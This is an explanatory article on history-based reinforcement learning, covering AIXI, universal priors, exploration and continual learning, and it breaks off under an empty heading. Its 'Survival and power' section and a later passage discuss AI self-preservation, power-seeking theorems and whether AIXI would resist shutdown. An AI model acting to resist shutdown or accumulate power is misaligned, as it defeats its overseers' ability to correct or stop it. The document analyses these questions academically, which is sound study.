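# History-based general reinforcement learning: agents without a given state set, and what is proved about their power-seeking and self-preservation

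## What is a history-based environment?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most of the theory describes the agent's surroundings as a fixed set of states, like the legal positions in chess, with probabilities for moving from one to another. History-based theory, sometimes called general or universal reinforcement learning, does not assume such a set. It treats an environment as a rule that uses the record of what the agent has done and observed so far, plus its next action, to assign probabilities to the next observation.

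The framework dates from 2000, when Hutter used it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* to define AIXI, an idealised agent for any environment that follows computable rules. That paper used terms from cybernetics: outputs, inputs and "credit". Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, restated the model in terms of rewards and values. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised, restated the definitions and listed the usual assumptions they drop: that the agent can see everything relevant, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses the framework to build a theory of agents that never stop learning, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*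 (2025) extends the framework to several agents at once, each with its own history.

### The definitions

The interface consists of a set A of actions that the agent can send and a set O of observations that it can receive. Abel and colleagues require only that there be at least two actions and one observation, and they allow both sets to be infinite as long as one can list their members. Leike requires both sets to be finite, which, together with bounded rewards and a suitable discount, guarantees that a best way of acting exists.

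A history is a finite sequence of actions and observations in the order in which they happened, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. The set H of all histories contains every such sequence of every length, including the empty one with which the agent starts. An environment is then a function

e: H × A → Δ(O),

where Δ(O) stands for the probability distributions over observations. Feed in a history and an action, and out comes a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is the matching function on the agent's side,

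π: H → Δ(A),

which gives a probability for each possible next action. Neither function has a limit on how far back it may reach. The very first observation may go on affecting what happens a million steps later. What an environment cannot do is depend on actions that the agent has yet to take.

Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and its policy, and this is generally the view in history-based theory. Programs that work differently inside, such as a neural network and a lookup table, count as the same agent if they respond the same way to every history.

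A policy π and an environment e together determine the probability of every history. That probability is the product, over all steps, of the probability π gives to the action taken and the probability e gives to the observation that followed. All statements about what an agent can "expect" refer to this distribution over histories.

Authors handle rewards in two ways. Hutter and Leike have the agent receive a percept at each step, which consists of an observation and a reward. The environment then assigns probabilities to percepts instead of observations alone. Abel and colleagues use a separate function from actions and observations to numbers, and leave open whether this function is part of the agent or outside it.

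The value of a policy after a history h is, roughly, the total reward that the agent can expect from then on. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, however, which would make policies impossible to compare. The usual remedy is to discount, which means giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and with r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards that come after h,

V(h) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | h].

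The factor in front rescales the result so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a value between 0 and 1. The alternative is average reward, which is the limit of the expected reward per step over the next k steps as k grows without bound. Anything that happens only in the short run doesn't affect this limit. Hutter avoided infinite sums by giving the agent a finite lifetime.

### A door that opens on every third press

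Suppose an agent can either press a button or wait, and can observe only whether a door is open or closed. Every third press opens the door for one step.

The current observation and action are not enough to predict the next observation. Suppose the agent has just observed "closed" and now presses. If it has already pressed once since the door last opened, the door stays closed; if it has pressed twice, the door opens. A counter modulo 3, which runs 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, moving one place at each press, is enough to predict exactly when the door opens. A press opens the door when the counter is at 2, and nothing else opens it.

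The history model uses a function e on histories instead of such a dial. e gives "open" probability 1 if the action is a press and the history already contains 2, 5, 8 or any later number of presses in that series, and probability 0 otherwise. This formula counts presses only because counting is a short way to write the function down. A table listing the door's response to each history and action would specify the same environment, and a reader could use it without noticing that the door opens on every third press.

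The table would be large. Each step has four possible outcomes, two actions times two observations, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories of ten steps. The actions fully determine the door's behaviour, so only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these histories can occur, one for each sequence of presses and waits. The counter sorts all 1,024 into three groups.

The sorting matters to the agent once there are rewards. Suppose the agent receives 1 whenever the door opens and 0 otherwise, it presses at every step, and γ is 0.9. The value is then about 0.30 with the dial at 0, 0.33 at 1 and 0.37 at 2. The last observation can be "closed" in all three cases, so no function of the last observation alone could give the right value. The average reward is one third in every case, because starting one or two presses ahead doesn't change the long-run average.

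### Markov decision processes as special cases

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and the action. This is why textbooks call the observations of such a process states. As a history-based environment, it is a function e that uses only the final entry of its first argument. The door is not a Markov decision process, but it would be one if the dial were visible.

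A partially observable Markov decision process still has a set S of states, but the agent can't see them. It also has a rule for how each action moves the environment from one state to the next, and a probability for each observation in each state. The door can be modelled this way with four hidden states. The dial has three positions, and position 0 needs two states because the door is open when a press has just brought the dial to 0 and closed if the agent has waited since.

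Any process of this kind defines a history-based environment, whose predictions are the average of the hidden states' predictions, weighted by how likely each state is given the history. Leike points out that the converse also holds if the set of states may be infinite, because the histories themselves can serve as states. The two models therefore describe the same environments and differ in what must be known at the start. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) assume some hidden state without loss of generality, but define value on histories because the history is all that the agent has. In their test environment, a maze on a grid, the agent senses only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. This allows only sixteen possible observations, and many places in the maze look alike.

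According to Leike, most games for the Atari 2600 console become Markov decision processes once the last four video frames count as a single observation. Language is harder to fit into this model, since a remark may depend on something said hours before. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes the Markov decision process as a convenient abstraction and finds that many modern environments, especially those with language, memory or tool use, violate its central assumption. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, starts from environments that may depend on the full history, but notes that researchers still develop and analyse most methods under stronger assumptions.

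### A state that never comes back

A Markov state is a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so the full history is trivially a Markov state. In 2000, Hutter used complete histories as the states in the standard equations of decision theory and noted that, as a result, "every state occurs at most once in the lifetime of the system". States never recur because each step makes the history longer and no action can shorten it.

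History-based theory therefore does have states in a sense, because the interface determines the set H. But it lacks a reusable set of states, given in advance, that the agent can return to and act differently in.

Treating histories as states undermines the usual learning guarantees. Algorithms for Markov decision processes typically learn by visiting every state many times, and their guarantees reflect this. One bound that Leike cites limits the reward a learner loses over t steps, compared with the best policy, to the order of d · S · √(A · t), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. If histories are the states, S is infinite, and so is d, since no path leads back to an earlier history, so the bound no longer limits the loss. Single observations can't be relied on to recur either. Hutter had in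 mind an agent that lives for about 2³² steps, with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept at each step.

A practical agent still has to treat some histories alike. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) give the agent a fixed function that sorts all histories into finitely many groups, which they call the agent's states. These states need not be Markov. For the door, grouping histories by the number of presses modulo 3 is a good choice and grouping them by the last observation is a poor one, but the definition allows both, and neither restricts how the door can behave.

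Because e can be any function, the past need not be a guide to the future. For example, a door that opens on every third press for a million steps and then stays shut forever is a valid history-based environment. A theorem about learning therefore needs more than this definition. Leike assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment belongs to a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. Bowling and Elelimy prefer to assume nothing about the environment and instead compare the agent's choices, in hindsight, with alternatives it could have followed.

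### Survival and power

The assumption that every mistake is reversible holds in an Atari game, where an agent that loses starts the same game again and so has little reason to be careful. In Leike's example, a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing from the experience because it may no longer exist. History-based environments can contain traps like this, which makes them a natural setting for questions about self-preservation.

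Those questions are usually discussed as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. The plainest candidate for such an intermediate goal is self-preservation, an agent's effort to keep itself running, since a machine can't fetch coffee, for example, once it has been shut down. A broader candidate is power-seeking, the effort to gain the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the pursuit of survival, resources and information as forms of it. The informal claim assumes a step from something being useful for many goals to agents being likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he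 also cares about other things.

Turning such a claim into a theorem requires defining "many goals", which is easy with a fixed, finite set of states. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) write a goal as a list of numbers, one reward for each state. Shuffling the list gives other goals, and one can count how many of the shuffled versions favour a given action. Shutdown is a state from which every action leads back to the same state. The power of a state is, up to a correction, the average over goals of the best value attainable from that state. All these definitions use a set of states that stays fixed while the goals vary, and Turner and colleagues confine their results to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. They expected the conclusions to carry over to partially observable environments but left the proof to others. Tarsney notes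 that an earlier theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares relied on a different fixed structure, a world divided into separate regions among which the agent allocates its resources.

When histories replace states, there is no finite list to shuffle, and the agent cannot stay in one history forever. Death is even harder to express. In what Leike calls the dualistic model, the agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. The function e gives a next observation after every history and action, so the definitions so far don't allow this exchange to end.

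## How does AIXI act without a given state set?

AIXI plans over histories. At each step it considers the actions it could take and every sequence of percepts that could follow, and it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It gets its probabilities by combining the predictions of every computer program that reproduces the history so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The formula is easiest to follow in the stages Hutter used to build up to it, starting with an agent that knows its environment.

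### An agent that knows its environment

Suppose an agent lives for m steps and knows the true environment, which the literature calls μ. It can find its best action by working backwards. At the last step, the value of an action is just its expected reward, so the agent can work out the best last action for each possible history. One step earlier, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of the history that results. Continuing back to the present gives

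V(h) = maxₐ Σₓ μ(x | h, a) · [r(x) + V(hax)],

where x runs over the possible percepts, r(x) is the reward contained in x, and hax is the history h with action a and percept x added. This is the Bellman equation, the central equation of sequential decision theory, with histories in place of states.

The agent has to look beyond the next reward. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the only reward is 1 for each win. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, even if the rewards also reflected the number of pieces on the board.

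Hutter calls the agent that knows the environment μ "AIμ" and claims no novelty for it. AIμ avoids the hard part of the problem because it has nothing to learn.

### An agent with several candidates

An agent that doesn't know μ can start from a list of candidate environments and give each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν). It then predicts with the weighted average

ξ(x₁…xₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

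where the sum runs over all candidates. This average is the Bayesian mixture. The double bar marks the actions as inputs. Candidates assign probabilities to percepts given the actions, and none to the actions themselves, so the agent's own choices never count as evidence. To plan, the agent uses ξ in the Bellman equation where AIμ uses μ.

After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that percept under that candidate. For example, suppose there are two candidates for the door from the previous section. In environment A, the door is open or closed with probability 1/2 each, whatever the agent does. In environment B, it opens on every third press. A starts with weight 1/8 and B with weight 1/32. The agent presses five times and observes closed, closed, open, closed, closed. Each of these percepts has probability 1/2 under A and probability 1 under B.

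| Percepts so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 2 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 1/32 | 1/32 | level |
| 5 | 1/256 | 1/32 | 8 to 1 for B |

If there are no other candidates, B now has probability 8/9 and A has 1/9. The probability that a sixth press opens the door is 8/9 · 1 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 17/18. If the agent waits, the probability of an open door is 1/18, so an agent rewarded for an open door will press. If the door had opened on the fourth press, B's weight would have dropped to zero permanently.

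The agent reaches this confident prediction without ever returning to an earlier state. It can do this because each candidate covers every possible history and its weight reflects the whole record. The rule "every third press" takes the place of a state, so nobody has to supply the dial's three positions in advance.

Leike shows that the value of any fixed policy under ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments, using the updated weights. The best value under ξ can be lower than the average of the best values in those environments, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in and must choose one policy for all of them.

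### Weights from program length

AIXI's list should contain every environment with computable rules, and AIXI weights them by simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print a description of the object. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas printing a typical record of a million coin tosses takes a program about as long as the record.

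Each candidate ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit halves the weight. In the example, A would have a complexity of 3 bits and B of 5. B would therefore start with a quarter of A's weight, but A loses a factor of two with every percept. Real programs would be far longer, but the same trade-off applies. All the weights together add up to at most 1. Hutter presents the scheme as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, and a principle of Epicurus, which keeps every explanation that fits the evidence.

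The scheme assumes realizability, which here means that the true environment is computable. Leike considers this a weak assumption. He notes that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

In the previous section, each environment's probabilities for the next percept add up to exactly 1. AIXI's candidate environments include semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1.

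The shortfall comes from programs that stop producing output. The universal mixture can also be defined as the probability that the machine prints a given sequence of percepts when it is fed the agent's actions and a program chosen by coin tosses. Some programs print two percepts and then run forever without printing a third. They add to the probability of those two percepts but not to the probability of any continuation. If they contribute a tenth of the probability of the two percepts, the probabilities of all possible third percepts, given the first two, add up to 0.9. No algorithm can filter out all these programs, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever print again.

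The candidates aren't limited to environments whose probabilities are computable and always add up to 1, because no program can list exactly those environments. Suppose one could. The weighted average of the list would then be computable, and a second program could use it to generate a sequence of bits, always choosing a next bit to which the average gives a probability of at most 0.6. At least one of the two bits always qualifies. The average's probability for the first n bits would be at most 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. But since a program generates this sequence, the list contains an environment that produces it with certainty. That environment has a fixed positive weight, and the average's probability for the first n bits can't fall below that weight. This is a contradiction, so the list can't exist.

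A slightly larger class can be listed. A probability is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. Lower bounds can't show that a probability is low, so no program can use them to generate the awkward sequence. AIXI's class consists of all chronological lower semicomputable semimeasures, where "chronological" means that percepts don't depend on later actions.

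If a semimeasure gives the possible next percepts a total probability of only 0.9, the missing 0.1 could be the probability that the environment ends or that the agent dies. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention both readings and say their results don't depend on either. They treat semimeasures mainly as "a technical trick", but other authors have since used the second reading to prove theorems about survival.

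### The planning formula

AIXI is the agent that plans with this universal mixture. Writing out the Bellman equation step by step, with h for the history before step k and m for the last step of the agent's life, gives Hutter's formula for the next action:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[xₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[xₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[xₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(xₖ…xₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ)

The square brackets show what each maximum or sum runs over. For each action available now, AIXI considers every percept that could follow. After each of those percepts, it assumes it will take the best next action, considers every percept that could follow that, and so on to the end of its life. It adds up the rewards along each path, weights each total by the probability of the path's percepts, and takes the action with the highest sum of weighted totals.

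The maxima and sums alternate because the agent can react to what it observes. Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, the first percept reveals which one, and the second action opens a box. With the second maximum inside the first sum, the agent always opens the right box, and the value is 1. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to choose a box before seeing the percept, and the value would be 1/2.

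The history affects AIXI's choice only through ξ, which Hutter writes as a sum over deterministic programs, each with weight 2^(−length). AIXI learns only by dropping programs from this sum when they would have printed a different percept from the one it received. The formula never merges two histories into one state, so similar histories lead to similar predictions only to the extent that short programs treat them alike.

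Leike's version replaces the fixed lifetime with discounting. There may be more than one best policy, since two actions can have the same value, and AIXI may then take either.

### What is proved

The strongest results concern prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal mixture for passive prediction in the 1960s, proved a bound on its errors for sequences of bits. The expected squared difference between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true probability, summed over all time, is at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the complexity of the true environment. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant. The mixture should then be off by more than 0.1 fewer than about 35,000 times in an infinite sequence.

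The reason is that the mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ gives any sequence of percepts, however long, at least that fraction of its true probability. Hutter showed that the argument also holds for an agent that acts, because the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof.

Leike deduces that as the agent follows any policy, the value the mixture assigns to that policy converges to its true value with probability 1, provided the true environment is in the class and is a proper probability measure. An earlier theorem by Hutter established this convergence only on average.

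Both results cover only the actions that the agent takes. Suppose one lever gives an average reward of 0.5 and another gives 0.9, but the prior assigns the second lever a low value. An agent that always pulls the first lever will learn that lever's value more and more accurately but gather no evidence about the second, so its predictions can be nearly perfect while it keeps choosing the worse lever.

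AIXI is also Bayes-optimal by definition, which means that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this expected reward into a measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its average value over all environments in the class, weighted by a prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent.

In 2003 Hutter claimed, but did not prove, that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He also noted that performance bounds like those for prediction can't hold for any agent that acts. For example, suppose that in one environment, choosing "left" first earns a reward of 1 forever and choosing "right" first earns 0 forever, while a second environment swaps these rewards. Every agent must make its first choice before it has any evidence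 about which environment it is in, so no agent does well in both.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that this doesn't set AIXI apart, because every policy, even one that chooses actions at random, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must differ after some history. The class contains an environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The second policy does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

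### How far from computable?

No program can implement AIXI. Hutter called it "uncomputable or, at best, approximable" in his first paper, and Leike worked out how uncomputable it is. A quantity is limit computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even though an observer can never be sure that it has settled. AIXI is not even limit computable, but for any fixed ε > 0 there is a limit computable policy whose value is within ε of the best. This is easier because an exactly optimal policy must pick the better of two actions however close their values are, while an ε-optimal policy may pick either when the gap is small enough.

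Hutter's remedy was AIXItl, an agent that considers all programs of at most l bits and runs each for t steps per cycle. He proved that it is at least as good, by a formal ordering of agents, as any other agent within the same limits. The difficult part is choosing the best of the programs' outputs, and his construction needs a formal proof system to do this. The computing time is of the order of t · 2ˡ, which is more than 10³⁰ times t when l is only 100. Researchers have built practical approximations that use much smaller classes of environments.

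### Too little exploration, or too much

A learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current history. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had once conjectured that it was. AIXI explores only while it expects, under its current weights, to gain more reward from exploring than it loses, and it can stop too early. The Bayes-optimal policy does converge to optimal behaviour in Markov decision processes where the agent always gets back to every state, if the agent also looks further and further ahead as it ages.

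Adding exploration solves the problem in general environments, at least formally. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp switches to a policy that only seeks information whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected value converges to the optimum.

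These guarantees are less attractive than they sound because some mistakes are irreversible. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best still possible from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing meets the standard perfectly from then on. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when, by its own estimate, they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

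Leike shows that the conflict disappears if the agent can recover from any mistake. Under some further conditions on the discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent then does almost as well per step, in the long run, as the best policy in hindsight. Without recoverability, no agent can guarantee this. AIXI's caution may keep it out of a trap or make it miss a large reward, and its prior determines which actions look dangerous to it.

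### Priors that dictate behaviour

Program length depends on the choice of universal machine, but this choice makes little difference for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant and adds at most a constant to the error bound. No such theorem exists for AIXI's actions, and Leike and Hutter explain why with two constructions. Both use the fact that a mixture is universal as long as every candidate has some positive weight, so one can give half of the total weight to any single environment in the class and still have a universal mixture.

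The indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The modified machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask, and wherever the mask has a 1, it flips the agent's action before the rest of the program receives it. All 2ᵐ masks have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program receives every possible sequence of actions with equal probability. The agent's choices then don't affect its percepts, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits and the construction stops working if the agent lives longer than m steps.

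The dogmatic prior is more troubling. It can be built from any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. An environment called "hell" behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior gives hell weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2.

If ε = 0.1, hell has ten times the weight of ξ, or 10/11 of the total. As long as the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. If the agent deviates, it expects zero reward with probability 10/11 and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it, and as long as that is above 0.1, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. AIXI would never find out even if another policy would earn close to 1 in the true environment.

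In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent predicts bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy π gets every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI earns 1/3 per step, less than it would by guessing at random. The threat against deviating from π fails only if the agent looks no further than the next reward.

The same construction undermines the intelligence measure. AIXI with a suitable prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior, and for some choices of the measure's prior, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

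One could allow only natural machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is that a natural machine and some reference machine should be able to run each other's programs with short interpreters. The dogmatic machine can pass this test if the original machine is the reference. For ε = 0.01, it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The interpreter for the other direction consists mainly of programs for π and for the original machine, and π can be as simple as "always press". The proposal also doesn't specify how to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines neutrally by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist.

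A claim such as "AIXI would prevent its own shutdown" is therefore incomplete until it specifies a prior or a condition on priors, since Bayes-optimality alone doesn't determine what AIXI does. For any computable policy that lets an operator switch the agent off, some universal prior makes that policy uniquely optimal for as long as its expected reward stays above ε. Another universal prior does the same for a policy of resisting. The threshold ε can be as small as one likes, but smaller values require a more lopsided prior. The theorem shows only that such priors exist, and an ordinary programming language might well lead to neither kind of dogmatism.

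### AIXI as a reference point in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses AIXI mainly as a limit or a starting definition. The most prominent example is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter. It places human-level AI and superintelligence on a single scale, the Legg–Hutter measure, with AIXI at the upper end. AIXI still doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, the report cautions, and a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. The report also argues that AIXI should be compared with a method of training a language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data.

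Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as automatically solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and as no longer exploring once it is sufficiently certain. This is correct relative to the prior, but theorems show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI certain enough never to explore at all. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from relevant sources as possible. That would replace an arbitrary prior with an informed one, though the data would have to cover the consequences of actions that the agent itself might never try. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, a theory from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build a modern engine.

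Other papers change only one part of the definition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, then introduces an agent called AIQI, which predicts its own future reward directly instead of modeling the environment. It predicts the total reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. With ten levels, a total of 0.37 counts as 0.3, and a large enough M makes the rounding error as small as desired.

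*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the universal mixture but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, including histories that end. Environments then need to produce only observations. The utility function must satisfy a continuity condition, roughly that events in the distant future make little difference to utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button at step n, and 0 if it never presses it. Pressing one step later always gives more utility, but waiting forever gives 0, so no policy is best.

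## How does continual reinforcement learning use histories?

Most reinforcement learning treats learning as a way to find a good policy, after which the agent can stop. Continual reinforcement learning studies problems in which the agent should keep learning, for example because the environment keeps changing. Abel and colleagues found that the field had no simple definition of such problems, and proposed that a problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning".

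It is hard to define when an agent has stopped learning in terms of histories, because a policy is a fixed function of the history, even when the agent, like AIXI, gathers evidence for as long as it acts. Abel and colleagues therefore compare the agent with a reference set of policies.

### Switching among reference policies

An agent basis B is any non-empty set of policies. A learning rule σ picks one member of B after each history, so σ(h) is a policy and σ(h)(h) is what that policy does after h. The basis *generates* an agent π if some learning rule satisfies

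π(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that can occur when π acts in the environment. In other words, switching among members of the basis can reproduce everything π does. The basis might contain every possible setting of a neural network's weights, for example. Gradient descent is then a learning rule, since it picks new weights after each experience.

The agent *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history h, there is a member b of the basis such that

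π(hh′) = b(hh′)

for every possible continuation h′. From h onwards the agent behaves exactly like b, as if it had stopped searching. One such history is enough, however improbable it is. Abel and colleagues note that one could relax this, for instance by counting an agent as having stopped when it stays close to a member of the basis.

An agent is a continual learning agent if the basis generates it but it never reaches the basis. Here, a reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment, a performance measure such as average reward, a set Λ of available agents, and a basis that generates all of Λ but doesn't contain all of it. The problem is continual if no agent with the highest performance in Λ ever reaches the basis. This definition assumes that a best agent exists, since otherwise the condition would hold trivially.

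Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever pays a coin per pull for 100 steps, then the right lever does for the next 100, and they alternate this way forever. The basis contains two policies, "always left" and "always right", and Λ contains every agent that switches between them. Each base policy earns half a coin per step on average. An agent that always pulls the paying lever earns a full coin per step, while any agent that settles on one lever averages half a coin from then on. The best agents therefore never stop switching, so the problem is continual.

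The best agent here doesn't need to learn anything in the ordinary sense. It can follow a fixed schedule from the first step, because the definition asks which agent does best in this one environment, whatever the agent's designer knew beforehand. So Abel and colleagues say only that an agent behaves *as if* it were searching. They mention that the definition could be extended to a set of environments.

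### Every agent can be described as searching

Their Theorem 3.1 shows how little the word "searching" demands. For any agent and environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it.

The proof constructs the base policies by numbering the possible histories 1, 2, 3 and so on. One base policy copies the agent on even-numbered histories and does something different on odd-numbered ones, and another does the reverse. Neither is the same as the agent, but a learning rule that always picks whichever policy copies the agent on the current history reproduces the agent exactly. The same construction works with three base policies, each copying the agent on every third history, or with any larger number.

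An agent that always pulls the left lever can count as a continual learning agent. Suppose P pulls left after an even number of steps and right after an odd number, and Q does the opposite. Relative to the basis {P, Q}, "always left" switches between P and Q at every step and never settles on either, so it qualifies. If the left lever always gives a reward and the only available agents are P, Q and "always left", then the task is a continual reinforcement learning problem, even though pulling one lever forever solves it.

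Theorem 4.1 lists properties of every continual problem. One is that no member of the basis is optimal, because each member has reached the basis from the start. Another is that the set of available agents contains some redundancy, because the smaller basis already generates it.

The theorem also shows that adding the best agents to the basis usually makes the problem stop being continual. The larger basis still generates everything the old one did. On the machine with alternating levers, one would add the timetable policy. This doesn't work when Λ contains nothing besides the old basis and the best agents, because the new basis would then be all of Λ, which the definition doesn't allow. The example with P, Q and "always left" is such a case, but the change would work if "always right" were added to the available agents.

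Abel and colleagues also prove that it is undecidable whether a basis generates a given set of agents, and whether an agent reaches a basis, so no algorithm can answer either question in every case. To prove the first result, they construct an environment that displays the successive steps of a computer program, and an agent that does nothing until the program halts and then acts. A basis containing only the policy "do nothing" generates this agent exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

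### Is the definition arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues consider the objection that the definition is empty because a problem can be continual relative to one basis and not another. In reply, they conjecture that any definition involving learning or convergence must rest on some arbitrary reference object. They also argue that the choice of basis is much narrower in practice, because designers pick a network that fits their memory and computing budget, and that network fixes the basis.

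The second reply is stronger. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper about systems in real use, gives a small example. A network with 32 units has 64 adjustable parameters, so the basis is the set of all possible settings of those parameters. If training uses steps that shrink to zero, the network settles on one setting and the agent stops learning. If the training method adapts the step size so that it never reaches zero, the agent is a continual learner. This distinction would be useful to an engineer who had chosen this network.

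But this makes "continual" a property of an environment and a design together. Two engineers with different networks could disagree about whether the same environment requires endless learning, and both could be right. Behdin and colleagues accept that changing the set of policies can turn a continual problem into a non-continual one. The choice of basis also matters for a language model that adapts to the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. Relative to a basis of weight settings, the model has stopped learning, but if the basis contains only policies that ignore earlier text, the model may still be switching between them.

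### The switching experiment

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten small grid worlds that have the same positions and moves but different walls and rewards. At each step, the environment switches to another grid with probability 0.001, or about once every 1,000 steps. The agent observes its position but not which grid it is in.

An experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each position and corrects the estimate after every step. One version kept the step size, which determines how far each correction goes, at 0.1. The other gradually reduced, or annealed, it to zero. Both explored by taking a random action 15% of the time. The version with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs.

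The basis consists of all policies that act on some fixed table of estimates with this rate of exploration. Each grid has a different best policy, so no single table stays best after a switch, and an agent that settles on one must lose reward. An agent with a step size of zero never corrects its estimates, but with a step size of 0.1, an old estimate keeps less than a tenth of its weight after 22 corrections.

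The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but hardly tests it. Abel and colleagues call the conclusion "unsurprising". They built endless change into the environment and compared an algorithm that can respond to it with one that eventually can't. They didn't vary the basis, which is the contested part of the definition, or include an agent that remembers all ten grids and works out from its recent experience which one it is in. Such an agent could avoid relearning a grid each time that grid returned. It would also be a fixed function of the history, and if it were the best agent available, adding it to the basis would make the problem non-continual.

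A second example, which has no experiment, is labelling objects. The agent receives +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, and the basis contains every fixed classifier. If a fixed classifier is optimal, the problem isn't continual. It is continual only if the labels or objects change so much that every best agent has to keep switching classifiers.

### Definitions without a basis

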